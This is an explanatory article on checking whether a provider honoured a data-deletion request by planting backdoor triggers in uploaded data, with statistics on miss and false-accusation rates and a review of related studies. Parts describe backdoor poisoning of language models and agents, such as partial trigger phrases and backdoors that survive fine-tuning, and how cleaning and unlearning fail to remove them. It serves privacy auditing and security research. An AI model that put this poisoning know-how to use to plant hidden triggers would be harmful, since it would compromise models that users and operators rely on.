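| AG News | 5.31 points | 0.981 | 0.262 |
| 20News | 15.72 points | 0.715 | 0.030 |

A verifier who ignored the model and randomly accused providers in one of every thousand cases would have a β of 0.999. Membership inference did barely better on EMNIST. It worked best on 20News, where the network performed much better on its training data than on new messages, so its outputs on the two differed. Wang and colleagues also consider membership inference a rough guide, because training and test sets usually contain similar samples.

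If the user is willing to accuse one honest provider in ten, membership inference becomes informative on four of the six data sets. A test with that error rate might justify further questions, but hardly a complaint to a regulator.

Sommer and colleagues used a simple version that compares the model's confidence with a fixed threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that most earlier attacks did poorly when limited to at most one false alarm in a thousand, and built an attack that was ten times more powerful at low false-alarm rates. But the strongest attacks rely on training additional reference models for comparison. A user checking a deletion request has only the single deployed model and cannot train others, which is the more realistic case that *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes.

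### What the calculation assumes

The binomial formula requires the answers to be independent, which is a reasonable assumption if the verifier picks the test pictures at random from a varied collection. If they use ten frames from each of three short videos, the model will probably respond the same way to every frame of a video, so the thirty queries provide little more evidence than three would. With three independent queries on CIFAR10, the cut-off would be two and the test would miss one dishonest provider in eight. The calculation also requires that the provider can't tell who is asking, since otherwise it could serve that user a special model.

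The calculation also assumes that the verifier knows p and q, but the verifier has only estimates. Suppose the model gives the target label to 29 of 30 pictures with the planted trigger and to 2 of 30 with a fresh one. The estimates are 96.7% and 6.7%, but the verifier can conclude only that p is at least 85.1% and q is at most 19.5%, each with 95% confidence. Sommer and colleagues recommend calculating with these cautious bounds, because understating p and overstating q can only make the test look weaker than it is. The cut-off then rises to 13 and β to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still very small but about seventeen orders of magnitude larger than the published figure for CIFAR10. Each bound also has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, so a verifier promising a false accusation rate of one in a thousand should use more than thirty queries to estimate q.

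More queries can't correct for a model that reacts by chance to one particular trigger. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, for people trying to prove that a company used their data. The false accusation rate should be how often the test would wrongly accuse across many models trained without the data, but the accuser has only one model. In their example, a model trained without a certain sample still responds as if it had been trained on it in half of training runs, while no other unseen sample has this effect. Someone who tests only the other samples would estimate a false accusation rate of zero when it is one half. Testing fresh triggers can mislead a verifier in the same way if the planted trigger happens to resemble one that another user planted.

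Zhang and colleagues propose a ranking test that doesn't require knowing q. For a deletion check, the verifier draws the trigger at random from a list of N candidates before uploading the data and leaves the others unused. After the deletion request, the verifier measures every trigger's success rate for the same target label and accuses the provider only if the planted trigger's rate is strictly the highest. If the provider retrained without the data, the new model does not depend on which trigger was drawn, so the planted one has at most a 1/N chance of coming first. Twenty triggers with thirty queries each would limit the false accusation rate to 5% with 600 queries. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 1,000 triggers and 30,000 queries, which a provider might well notice. The test is also stricter towards approximate unlearning, because a faint remnant of the backdoor could be enough to put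 the planted trigger first.

The formula for β assumes that p stays the same after the request, as it would if the provider left the model unchanged. If the provider instead weakened the trigger but kept the rest of the data, and p fell from 95.67% to 30%, the provider would pass the CIFAR10 test 43% of the time.

### From the miss rate to a belief about the provider

Sommer and colleagues call 1 − β the deletion confidence and describe it as "the confidence the user has that the server has deleted their data". This description is easy to misread, because β is the probability of a pass if the provider kept the data. A user who has just seen a pass wants to know the probability that the provider kept the data, which also depends on how common cheating is.

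The lone EMNIST user who marked fifty digits had a β of 0.03 at an α of 0.001. Imagine 1,000 providers, each tested by such a user, of which 900 ignore deletion requests. The test catches 873 of these and passes 27. Nearly all of the 100 honest providers pass too. Of the roughly 127 providers that pass, 27 kept the data, which is 21%. In general, if π is the share of providers that ignore requests,

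$$P(\text{kept}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

If half of the providers cheat, the result is 2.9%, which happens to be close to β. If one in twenty cheats, it is 0.16%. If the user had marked a hundred digits, β would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, and the share of cheating providers would hardly matter. The user's remaining doubts would then be about the assumptions behind the calculation.

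The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many providers ignore requests. Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 providers of which only 100 ignore requests, again with a β of 0.03 and an α of 0.001. It catches 97 of them but also accuses about 100 honest providers, so about half of its accusations are false. A regulator that tests many mostly honest companies should therefore set α well below 0.001. If the trigger is strong, it can do this by raising the cut-off and still catch almost every provider that left its model unchanged.

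## Errors that arise without deception

The error rates calculated so far assume that every trigger behaves like the average one and that the model stays the same between measurements. But triggers vary, and providers change their models for reasons unrelated to deletion requests. An honest provider can therefore be wrongly accused, and a provider that kept the data can pass the test without trying to evade it.

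### Collisions between triggers

Suppose a provider deletes Anna's pictures and retrains the model. Ben, another user, has planted a similar trigger with the same target label, "truck", and has not asked for deletion. The retrained model has learned Ben's trigger, so it labels many of Anna's triggered pictures "truck", and Anna wrongly concludes that the provider kept her data.

Sommer and colleagues found these errors when they looked at individual users instead of averages. Most users got the right answer, but a few measured a high backdoor success rate even though the model had never been trained on their data. On the EMNIST digit dataset, a few deleted users still measured high rates as more users planted triggers, while q, the average rate for deleted users, hardly changed.

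Sommer and colleagues suspect similar triggers but did not check which ones had collided. For two users who choose at random on EMNIST, the probability of sharing at least three of four pixels, enough for their triggers to interfere, is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 780 + 1}{\binom{784}{4}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

and it drops to 2 × 10⁻⁸ if they must also pick the same target label. Even with 800 triggers in the model and 200 deleted users, one would expect only 0.003 such collisions in total. Looser overlaps are a more likely cause. Two random triggers share at least one pixel 2% of the time, so with 800 triggers in the model, a deleted user shares a pixel with about 16 of them, one or two of which also have the same label. Image networks also tend to react alike to slightly shifted patterns, so neighbouring pixels may be enough.

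Experiments with other kinds of trigger show that a partial or similar pattern can also activate a backdoor. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted several kinds of trigger in a CIFAR10 model one after another. After they planted a small checkerboard patch, the model also gave the target label to every picture with a different, computer-optimised pattern that they had not yet planted.

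Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found that part of a trigger phrase can activate a backdoor. They trained a language model to give a chosen wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". The word "James" alone produced that label 42.7% of the time, compared with about 20% for a phrase they had not planted. When they also planted phrases with similar words, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" alone rose to 70.9%.

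If another user's trigger keeps a deleted trigger working 42.7% of the time, the user who deleted it will accuse an honest provider in about 40% of tests. This assumes that q is 20% and that the user makes thirty queries and tolerates a false accusation rate of one in a thousand. Under those conditions, the user accuses the provider when 14 or more queries return the target label.

Even rare collisions can push the false accusation rate far above the chosen limit. If one deleted user in a hundred has a trigger that always works because of another user's trigger, the real rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the limit of 0.1%. Running more queries doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the trigger's misleading success rate.

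A user can avoid some collisions by trying their trigger before uploading anything and picking another if it already works. This doesn't protect them from triggers that others plant later. An organisation running many tests could assign the triggers itself, but if no two may share a pixel, a 28-by-28-pixel image has room for only 196 triggers.

### How a miss rate of 10⁻²⁴ becomes one in 26

Variation between users also affects the miss rate, β. For CIFAR10, Sommer and colleagues calculated a β of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ from the average p and q. When they simulated individual users, the miss rate was 3.8 × 10⁻², or about one in 26.

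The first calculation treats every user as having a p of 95.67%. But the same average could come from 96 users whose triggers work 99.4% of the time and four whose triggers work only 8% of the time. The 96 would practically never miss undeleted data. The four would miss it almost every time, so the group as a whole would miss it in about 4% of tests. In general, the average of the users' miss rates is not the miss rate of an average user:

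$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta(p_i) \neq \beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)$$

The simulation also allowed q to vary. A user accused the provider only if their own p and q were far enough apart for the estimated β to fall below one in a thousand. So a user could miss undeleted data because the model had learned their trigger badly, or because the trigger they used to estimate q happened to work. A user can notice both problems before requesting deletion, so many of these misses could have been counted as inconclusive tests instead.

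One in 26 is the better figure for a user who has not checked their own trigger, because the tiny value applies to a user whose p and q are known to be average.

### Pooling results and using several triggers

Users can reduce these errors by combining their results. Sommer and colleagues simulated groups of users who made thirty queries each and averaged their values of p and q. The table shows how often users accepted the deletion even though the provider had kept the data.

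| Users | EMNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | AG News | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.04% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.004% | 1.3% | none seen |
| 3 | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | 0.04% | none seen |

The gain is about what you would expect if users fail independently. Two CIFAR10 users who each fail 3.8% of the time would then both fail 0.14% of the time, and the simulated figure is 0.1%.

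Sommer and colleagues recommend pooling to prevent false accusations, but the table reports misses. Whether pooling prevents false accusations depends on the cut-off. Three CIFAR10 users send 90 queries between them, and with a q of 7.75% the lowest cut-off that keeps α at one in a thousand is 16. If one user's trigger collides and always works, an honest provider's model will return about 35 target labels, and all three users will falsely accuse the provider. With a cut-off of 45, the honest provider passes despite the collision, and a provider that kept the data still fails because its model would return about 86 target labels. A group should therefore set its cut-off about halfway between the counts expected if the data was deleted and if it was kept.

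Pooling can't correct an error that affects everyone at once, such as a provider removing all backdoors from its model. Pooling also assumes the provider treated all requests alike.

A user working alone can plant several triggers with different target labels and judge the provider by the one with the lowest success rate. If one trigger in a hundred collides, two independent triggers both collide only once in 10,000 cases. But a provider that kept the data will pass if any of the triggers is weak. With three triggers that each fail 3.8% of the time, such a provider passes 11% of tests, unless the user discards the weak triggers before requesting deletion. The triggers also have to share the marked samples. The CIFAR10 users marked 48 pictures each, so planting three triggers would leave 16 pictures per trigger, and the model hardly learns a trigger from that many.

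### Cleaning a model of backdoors

A provider that removes backdoors as a precaution against attackers may remove the verifier's trigger too. If it also ignores the deletion request, it will pass the test without meaning to cheat.

Sommer and colleagues tried three cleaning methods on CIFAR10. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model give a particular label, then briefly retrains the model on correctly labelled pictures with that change. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains a copy of the model on a small clean data set, then adjusts the original so that its inner layers respond like the copy's. SPECTRE removes training samples whose representations inside the model are statistical outliers, then trains a new model on the rest.

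| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy | p | q | Expected target labels in 30 queries | β at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 95.67% | 7.75% | 29 | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.92% | 75.90% | 10.99% | 23 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NAD | 88.72% | 74.94% | 9.60% | 22 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SPECTRE | 90.15% | 59.41% | 7.32% | 18 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The test still worked against all three, although these β values are again for an average user. SPECTRE came closest to defeating it, usually removing 40% to 60% of the marked samples.

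The experiment that removed marked samples at random gives a rough idea of how many more would have had to be removed to make the test unreliable. With half of them gone, p was 80.55%, and the model gave the target label to about 24 of 30 triggered pictures, far above the cut-off of eight (β = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰). With 70% gone, p fell to 25.15%, and the model gave the target label to only seven or eight. This was below the cut-off, which had risen to nine because q was slightly higher, so a provider that had kept the data would usually pass (β = 0.798). A user willing to falsely accuse one honest provider in ten could lower the cut-off to five, but would still miss undeleted data about a fifth of the time.

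For a model with ten classes, thirty queries and a cut-off of nine, β depends on p as follows:

| p | β |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.021 |
| 40% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.59 |

A user with thirty queries therefore needs a p of about 60%, and SPECTRE reduced p to just below that. Random removal reduced it less, to about 80% when half of the marked samples were gone. SPECTRE may have found nearly all of some users' samples and few of others', but the published averages are not enough to tell.

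### What newer defences do

Xue and colleagues describe the test as robust against state-of-the-art backdoor defences, but they base this on three defences that date from 2019 to 2021. Newer experiments suggest the test is less robust than they describe.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. The table shows some of their results, averaged over several networks and types of trigger, for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger.

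| Defence | Trigger success left at 0.5% poisoning | Trigger success left at 5% poisoning | Clean accuracy at 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0% | 20.5% | 61.8% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 22.0% | 62.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 47.5% | 12.2% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 17.4% | 2.8% |

How much these figures matter to a verifier depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, q is around 1%, and four target labels in thirty predictions are enough to accuse the provider. A provider that kept the data and used NAD to reduce p to 20.5% would pass 11% of the time. With ten classes and a q of 10%, it would pass more than 90% of the time with the same p. AIBD and Metasift pose little threat to the test because they leave the model with so little accuracy that few providers would serve it.

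On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, most defences either left the trigger working or ruined the model. Metasift was the exception, reducing trigger success to below 1% while keeping accuracy at about 71%. If a provider used it, a verifier would have almost no trigger success to measure. For more than half of the defences, repeated runs with the same settings gave very different trigger success rates, so whether a user's trigger survives can depend partly on chance.

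Cleaning worked much better in experiments with a single trigger on CIFAR10 than in the experiment of Sommer and colleagues, where NAD left the trigger's success rate at about 75%. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) marked 5% or 10% of the training pictures and then applied NAD, which reduced the success rate to between 7% and 10%, about the level of chance. A newer method, BAN, reduced it to between 8% and 21%.

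The number of triggers may explain part of the difference, since a lone verifier's backdoor may be easier to erase by accident than one of many. Sommer and colleagues tested a model in which many users had separate triggers and labels, and found that the defences weakened as more users took part. Li and colleagues tested removal methods on models with ten kinds of trigger, and no method fully eliminated any of them.

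In the 2026 study, the researchers could still make models cleaned with NAD produce the target label in 63% to 85% of cases by using the models' internals to compute small changes to individual pictures. This does not fix the test, because an outside verifier cannot see the internals. It is also weak evidence that the old backdoor survived, since changes of that size can fool an ordinary image classifier too.

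For language models, *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that none of the defences it tested fully suppressed triggers made of natural-sounding phrases. This is encouraging for a verifier, but a language model had designed those triggers to be hard to detect and erase. Four random words in a news article may be easier to remove.

### Later training

Providers also keep training their models on new data, which can gradually make a trigger stop working. Sommer and colleagues continued training their CIFAR10 model for four passes over 3,840 new clean pictures, a tenth of the size of the original training set, and the trigger success rate fell only slightly. A provider that updates its model for months would use far more data, so this experiment supports relying on the test only soon after p is measured.

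Other users' triggers can weaken a user's backdoor more than clean data can. When Li and colleagues planted several triggers in sequence, the success rate of the first, a single changed pixel, fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the second and to 2.48% after the third. A verifier who saw that drop would mistake it for a deletion.

Language models give mixed results:

- *A trigger built to last.* *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted a trigger in a model that classified film reviews and then trained the model on programming and mathematics problems. The trigger still worked 67% of the time. When the later training also included clean film reviews, the rate was 100%, presumably because they kept the original task fresh.
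- *A heavily poisoned model.* In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), triggers in AI agents kept a success rate above 90% after further training on thousands of clean examples. But a quarter to a half of the original training data had carried the trigger, far more than any one user could contribute.

Distillation is a greater problem. A provider distils a model by training a second one, the student, to imitate its answers, often because the student is cheaper to run. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), ordinary triggers worked almost perfectly in the original image models, but hardly ever in students distilled from them using clean pictures. The students were never trained on pictures containing the trigger, so they did not learn the response to it. A provider that replaces its model with a distilled version after a deletion request can therefore pass the test, even though the student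 learned from a model that still contained the user's data.

### Differential privacy

Some providers limit from the start what a model can learn from any one person. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any training outcome by no more than a set factor. For a training procedure A, two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible models,

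$$P(A(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The usual training method limits how far each sample can move the weights in one step and then adds random noise.

The definition also limits what a trigger test can detect. Let D include the user's data and D′ leave it out, and let S contain the models that would lead the user to accuse the provider. The chance of catching undeleted data, 1 − β, is then at most

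$$1-\beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha+\delta$$

With an ε of 2 and an α of 0.001, this is about 0.7%. Changing the trigger or making more queries cannot improve on it, as long as the guarantee covers everything the user contributed.

But many guarantees cover only a single sample, and users can get around either kind by all planting the same trigger. Sommer and colleagues tried this on EMNIST with an ε of 2 and thirty queries. With ten users sharing a trigger, p was 10.8%, no better than chance. With twenty, p was 21.2% and β was still 0.91. With thirty, p was 51.7% and β was 0.014, and with forty, p was 74.2% and β was 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. A private individual would struggle to recruit forty testers, though a regulator could do it.

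Sommer and colleagues doubt that many providers will train this way, because the noise makes models less accurate and protecting all of a user's data at once takes an enormous data set. If a provider does, a failed trigger is less worrying than it is after cleaning, because the model learned little from any one person in the first place.

### When to call a test inconclusive

Sommer and colleagues rely on measuring p before the deletion request to guard against all of these causes of failing to detect that data was not deleted. If p was already close to q, a low backdoor success rate after the request is no evidence of deletion, and the user should record the test as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

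The user should fix the lowest acceptable p in advance, for example 60% for ten classes and thirty queries. If p is lower, they can send more queries or plant a stronger trigger before making the request. Switching to a stealthier backdoor can weaken verification, as Wang and colleagues note happened to some extent with the invisible triggers of an earlier scheme.

The check works if the trigger was already weakened when the user measures p. A provider that filters its training data, cleans every model before release or trains with differential privacy will show a low p from the start. The check fails if the weakening happens later. Suppose a user measures a p of 95% in March and requests deletion in April. In May the provider ignores the request but replaces its model with a distilled version, and in June the trigger success rate is 8%, just as it could be after an honest deletion.

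Measuring p just before the request shortens this gap but can't close it, because the provider needs time to comply. The user also can't refresh the trigger during that time, because sending the marked data again would put back what the provider is supposed to remove.

A control trigger can expose many of these cases. The verifier plants a second trigger through another account and never asks the provider to delete that account's data. If only the first trigger stops working, deletion is the most likely explanation. If both stop working, the provider has probably changed the whole model, and the result is inconclusive. One control can fail by chance, so a regulator would want several.

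| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger works before the user has uploaded any data | Collision with a trigger already in the model, or a model that favours the target label | Choose a new trigger and label, and test again |
| p is close to q before the request | Too few marked samples, filtering, cleaning or differential privacy; the provider may also not have used the data | Send more queries or plant a stronger trigger; if p stays low, record the test as inconclusive |
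| p falls while the user is waiting to make the request | Later training, or other users' triggers | Send marked data again, measure p, then request deletion promptly |
| Fresh triggers give very different values of q | One of them collides with a planted trigger | Test more fresh triggers and use a cautious, high estimate of q |
| After the request, one trigger still works but the user's others are near q | Collision, or incomplete deletion | Compare with other users' results before accusing the provider |
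| After the request, the rate lies between q and p | Partial cleaning, later training or incomplete deletion | Check the control triggers and repeat with more queries |
| After the request, the user's trigger and the controls all fall to q | Cleaning, distillation or heavy retraining | Record the test as inconclusive |
| After the request, the user's trigger falls to q and the controls still work | Deletion of the marked data | Accept that the trigger has gone |

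## What the trigger's disappearance says about the rest of the data

Suppose the user's trigger stops working after the deletion request while the control triggers still work. The user can be fairly sure that the model has lost the trigger. But nobody files a deletion request to get rid of four altered pixels. They want their unmarked photographs out of the model, and to conclude that these are gone too, they have to reason like this:

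1. The trigger no longer works.
2. Whatever removed the trigger also removed the influence of the unmarked data.
3. Therefore the influence of the unmarked data is gone.

The queries show only that the trigger no longer works. The user has to assume that the provider also unlearned the unmarked data, and how safe this assumption is depends on the unlearning method.

### If the provider retrains

Exact unlearning supports the assumption well because retraining drops the marked and unmarked samples together. For this reason, Wang and colleagues accept trigger tests here, though they are otherwise critical of them.

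The model can still learn from the unmarked data after the trigger disappears if the provider also has that data from another source. Suppose Anna's cousin uploaded the same holiday photographs to the service. Only Anna's upload contains the marked versions, so retraining without her records removes the trigger, but the model still learns from her cousin's copies.

The deletion request also has to include the marked samples. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, users asked the provider to delete a few unmarked samples and left the marked ones in training. After an honest retraining, the trigger still worked on 100% of marked samples on MNIST and CIFAR10, and on 93% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of the trigger method. The model behaved as it should, since it had trained on the marked samples again, but a user who relied on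 the result to judge whether the request was carried out would accuse an honest provider. Someone who might later want to delete a single album would have to give each album its own trigger, and each trigger takes at least fifty marked samples.

### If the provider adjusts the existing model

Approximate unlearning may remove the trigger and the influence of the unmarked data at different rates. The trigger is a narrow rule that conflicts with the rest of the training set, so a small change to the model may be enough to break it. An ordinary picture of a cat helps shape features that the model also uses for other cats, so its influence may be harder to remove.

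Wang and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST with an approximate method called variational Bayesian unlearning (VBU). As unlearning went on, the model's accuracy on the marked samples fell quickly, while its accuracy on the unmarked samples it was supposed to forget fell much more slowly. They conclude that the trigger can vanish completely while the unmarked data is still in the model.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what a model has kept from its training data, though, because a good model also classifies unfamiliar digits correctly. In the same experiment, accuracy fell slowly on test digits the model had never trained on, too. The result shows that the trigger stops working early, but not how much the unmarked digits still influenced the model at that point.

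The filtering experiment by Sommer and colleagues gives clearer evidence. When they removed 90% of the marked CIFAR10 pictures from training and kept all the unmarked ones, the trigger worked no better than chance. Each participating user had about 96 training pictures, half of them marked, so the model still learned from roughly 53 of the 96. A trigger can therefore fail in a model that has trained on more than half of a user's data.

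### The limit on the miss rate

The miss rate β does not cover this situation, because its calculation assumes that the trigger still works as well as it did before the request. Let r be the trigger success rate at the time of the test. With n queries and a cut-off of c, the user accuses the provider with probability

$$P(\text{accuse})=P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,r)>c)$$

If the model has lost the trigger, r equals q, whatever else it has kept. The user chose c so that a provider fails the test with probability at most α when r equals q. A provider whose model has lost the trigger but is still influenced by the unmarked data therefore passes with probability at least 1 − α.

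For the CIFAR10 experiment, with thirty queries and a cut-off of eight, the probabilities are:

| What the model has lost | Trigger success rate | Probability of an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.67% | 1 − 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The trigger and the unmarked data | 7.75% | 0.00032 |
| The trigger only | 7.75% | 0.00032 |

The published β of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ applies to a provider that did nothing. If the model has lost only the trigger, the test misses the remaining data 99.97% of the time. Using more queries or a different cut-off doesn't help, because the counts follow the same distribution as for a provider that removed everything. Any rule that flags more of these models also flags more from honest providers.

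Imagine 1,000 providers, of which 600 retrain, 100 do nothing and 300 use an approximate method that removes the trigger but leaves the influence of the unmarked data. The test catches practically all of the 100 that did nothing. About 900 providers pass, and a third of them still have a model shaped by the user's data. If s is the share of providers that remove only the trigger and π the share that do nothing, then for a tiny β

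$$P(\text{unmarked data remains}\mid\text{pass})\approx\frac{s}{1-\pi}$$

The test itself provides no estimate of s. That has to come from knowledge of the unlearning methods that providers use.

The theorem behind the test is still correct. It defines p as the trigger success rate when the provider has not deleted the data, and users set p to the rate they measured before requesting deletion. That value is right if the provider left its model unchanged. If the model has lost only the trigger, p should equal q, and the formula then gives a "deletion confidence" of at most α.

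In their survey, Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which test a model's answers, and parametric ones, which examine its weights. They say the parametric methods offer theoretical guarantees of forgetting. A trigger test is behavioural, but its theorem does not conflict with the survey, because the theorem limits only the risk of misjudging whether the trigger still works. It has no term for the influence of the unmarked data. The survey also cites research in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another.

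### The dispute over approximate unlearning

Sommer and colleagues nevertheless recommend their test for approximate unlearning. They suggest that an honest provider could use it to measure how well deletion methods work when they lack strict guarantees. Wang and colleagues hold that the test is suitable only for exact unlearning.

The original experiments can't settle this, because Sommer and colleagues only simulated deletion and did not run an approximate unlearning method. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) also points out this omission.

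If the trigger still works after an approximate method has run, the method has failed to remove something it was supposed to remove, and a provider can reject it for that reason. If the trigger is gone, the provider knows only how the method handles triggers, which isn't enough to show that the method is good.

An early example shows how easily a pass can be over-read. He, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPOBLIVIATE*, proposed a method that saves some of the work of retraining. The provider trains on the data in blocks, one after another, and stores a copy of the model after each block. To delete a sample from block d, the provider goes back to the copy made just before that block and retrains from there without the sample. After t further blocks, when the sample's effect on training has more or less settled, the retraining stops. The provider then adds the changes that the original model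 went through during the remaining blocks:

$$M' = R_{d+t} + (M_B - M_{d+t})$$

Here R is the retrained model, M the stored original and B the number of blocks. The added changes come from a training run that included the deleted sample, so the method depends on the assumption that the sample's effect had settled.

To check the method, He and colleagues planted a trigger in 500 pictures (1,000 for ImageNet), then deleted those pictures. The table averages results over three positions of the marked block, using the faster of two settings. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

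| Data set | Trigger success before deletion | After full retraining | After DeepObliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.7% | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| SVHN | 82.9% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 80.4% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

He and colleagues took this as proof that their method had deleted the marked data. The method clearly removed most of the trigger's effect, but on all four data sets the rates stayed slightly above those of full retraining, which may mean that a trace was left. A user with thirty queries would not notice the difference. On CIFAR10, they would expect four or five target labels instead of the three or four after full retraining, and they would need almost 5,000 queries to tell the two rates apart with error rates of one in a thousand.

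The forget set also contained only marked pictures, so the experiment did not test whether the method removes unmarked ones, which is what its customers would use it for.

### When the planted data is harder to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested approximate methods more severely. They planted several kinds of altered samples in the training data for a CIFAR10 image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model they trained to judge film reviews. They then gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of planted samples and up to a tenth of the compute used for the original training. No method matched retraining across all the kinds of planted data.

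The language experiment comes closest to a verifier's trigger. The planted samples, 1.5% of the reviews, taught GPT-2 a chosen response to texts that contain a particular word, such as "Disney". No unlearning method tested on GPT-2 fully removed that response. On the image classifier, the planted samples made the model misclassify particular test pictures without any trigger. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the samples to be forgotten, reduced this effect but did not bring a similar improvement on GPT-2.

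Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models:

- *Distance.* Planted samples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary samples, so a method with a limited budget runs out of steps before it has moved them back.
- *Direction.* Planted samples move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the changes that ordinary data produces. Further training on the remaining data then does little to reverse the effect.

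This looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, since their trigger faded first. The methods may account for the difference. VBU works from the samples to be forgotten and can target the trigger directly, while several of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only continue training on the remaining data.

The trigger's disappearance is good evidence that the ordinary data is gone too only if planted data is always the hardest kind to remove. These results suggest that it can be, but a method that works directly on the marked samples may remove the trigger more easily than anything else, and an outside user doesn't know which method the provider ran. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning methods, also found that their success at removing planted data varied considerably with the type and setting of the poisoning.

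The uncertainty affects failed tests too. A trigger that still works shows that the provider has not fully removed the marked samples, but it may have removed the unmarked ones. Trigger behaviour can even appear for the first time after unlearning, as Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. found in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) and Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026).

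### Seeds inside the genuine samples

If the trouble is that the marked samples are a separate group with wrong labels, an obvious remedy is to mark the genuine samples and leave their labels alone. Wang and colleagues do this in SMS, which stands for self-supervised model seeding. The user blends a small secret pattern, the seed s, into each picture x:

$$x_s = (1-v)\,x + v\,s$$

The value of v, between 0 and 1, sets the seed's strength at each point of the picture. In the experiments, the seed was a small noisy image of a digit in one corner.

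Learning the seed does not help a classifier when the pictures are correctly labelled. The provider therefore also trains the model to reproduce each picture it receives. Both tasks share most of the network, so the internal features that help to recognise a dog must also contain enough detail to reproduce the picture, including the seed. For each query, the model returns a label and a reconstruction.

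The user trains a small classifier to detect the seed in pictures and applies it to the reconstructions. If it finds the seed before the request but not afterwards, the user concludes that the provider has removed the sample. Wang and colleagues tested this with seeds in 0.6% of the training data. The table shows how often the classifier found the seed and how much running time SMS added to training without verification.

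| Data set | Before deletion | After full retraining | After SISA | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR10 | 97.67% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| CelebA | 95.38% | 2.05% | 3.41% | 40% |

SMS did not reduce accuracy on the main task. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 89.57% with SMS and 89.25% without it, perhaps because learning to reconstruct the images gave the model better features. The users here asked to have individual samples deleted, which an ordinary trigger test can't check unless those samples carry the trigger.

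The seed also disappeared after VBU and the other approximate method tested. To argue that the rest of the sample must have gone with it, Wang and colleagues compare how much information the model's internal representation z holds about the whole seeded picture and about its label y:

$$I(z;y) \ll I(z;x_s)$$

A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and a picture carries far more, so forgetting everything about the picture is a stricter requirement than forgetting a label. But the user checks only for the seed, which is a small part of the picture. The inequality does not rule out a model that stops redrawing the corner with the digit but still redraws the dog. SMS makes it more plausible that the seed and the sample disappear together, because both now belong to the same training example, but the user still has to assume that they do.

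Visible seeds work much better than hidden ones. On CIFAR10, the user's classifier found the seed 97.67% of the time at full strength, but only 65.67% at v = 0.2, where the digit was almost invisible. The test also requires the network to fail at reconstructing seeds it never trained on. A network that could copy any picture would reproduce the seed even without having trained on it, and the user would accuse an honest provider.

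SMS also lacks the main practical advantage of the original test, which needed nothing from the provider. SMS requires the provider to add the reconstruction task, train it honestly, hand over its output and accept about 40% more running time. The companies that users most want to check would probably not agree to this.

### Watermarks in text

The text a language model writes gives a verifier much more evidence than a single label. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure how much of an owner's data is still in such a model. Before handing over their texts, each owner rewrites them with software that keeps the meaning but makes the choice of words follow a faint statistical pattern. A secret key, different for each owner, determines the pattern. A model trained on these texts reproduces the pattern in its own writing.

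After a deletion request, the owner prompts the model with passages from their texts and uses the key to score the answers. A score near zero means the pattern is gone. The owner doesn't need the model's weights or probabilities. Every text carries the mark, so the test doesn't require a separate group of doctored samples or false labels.

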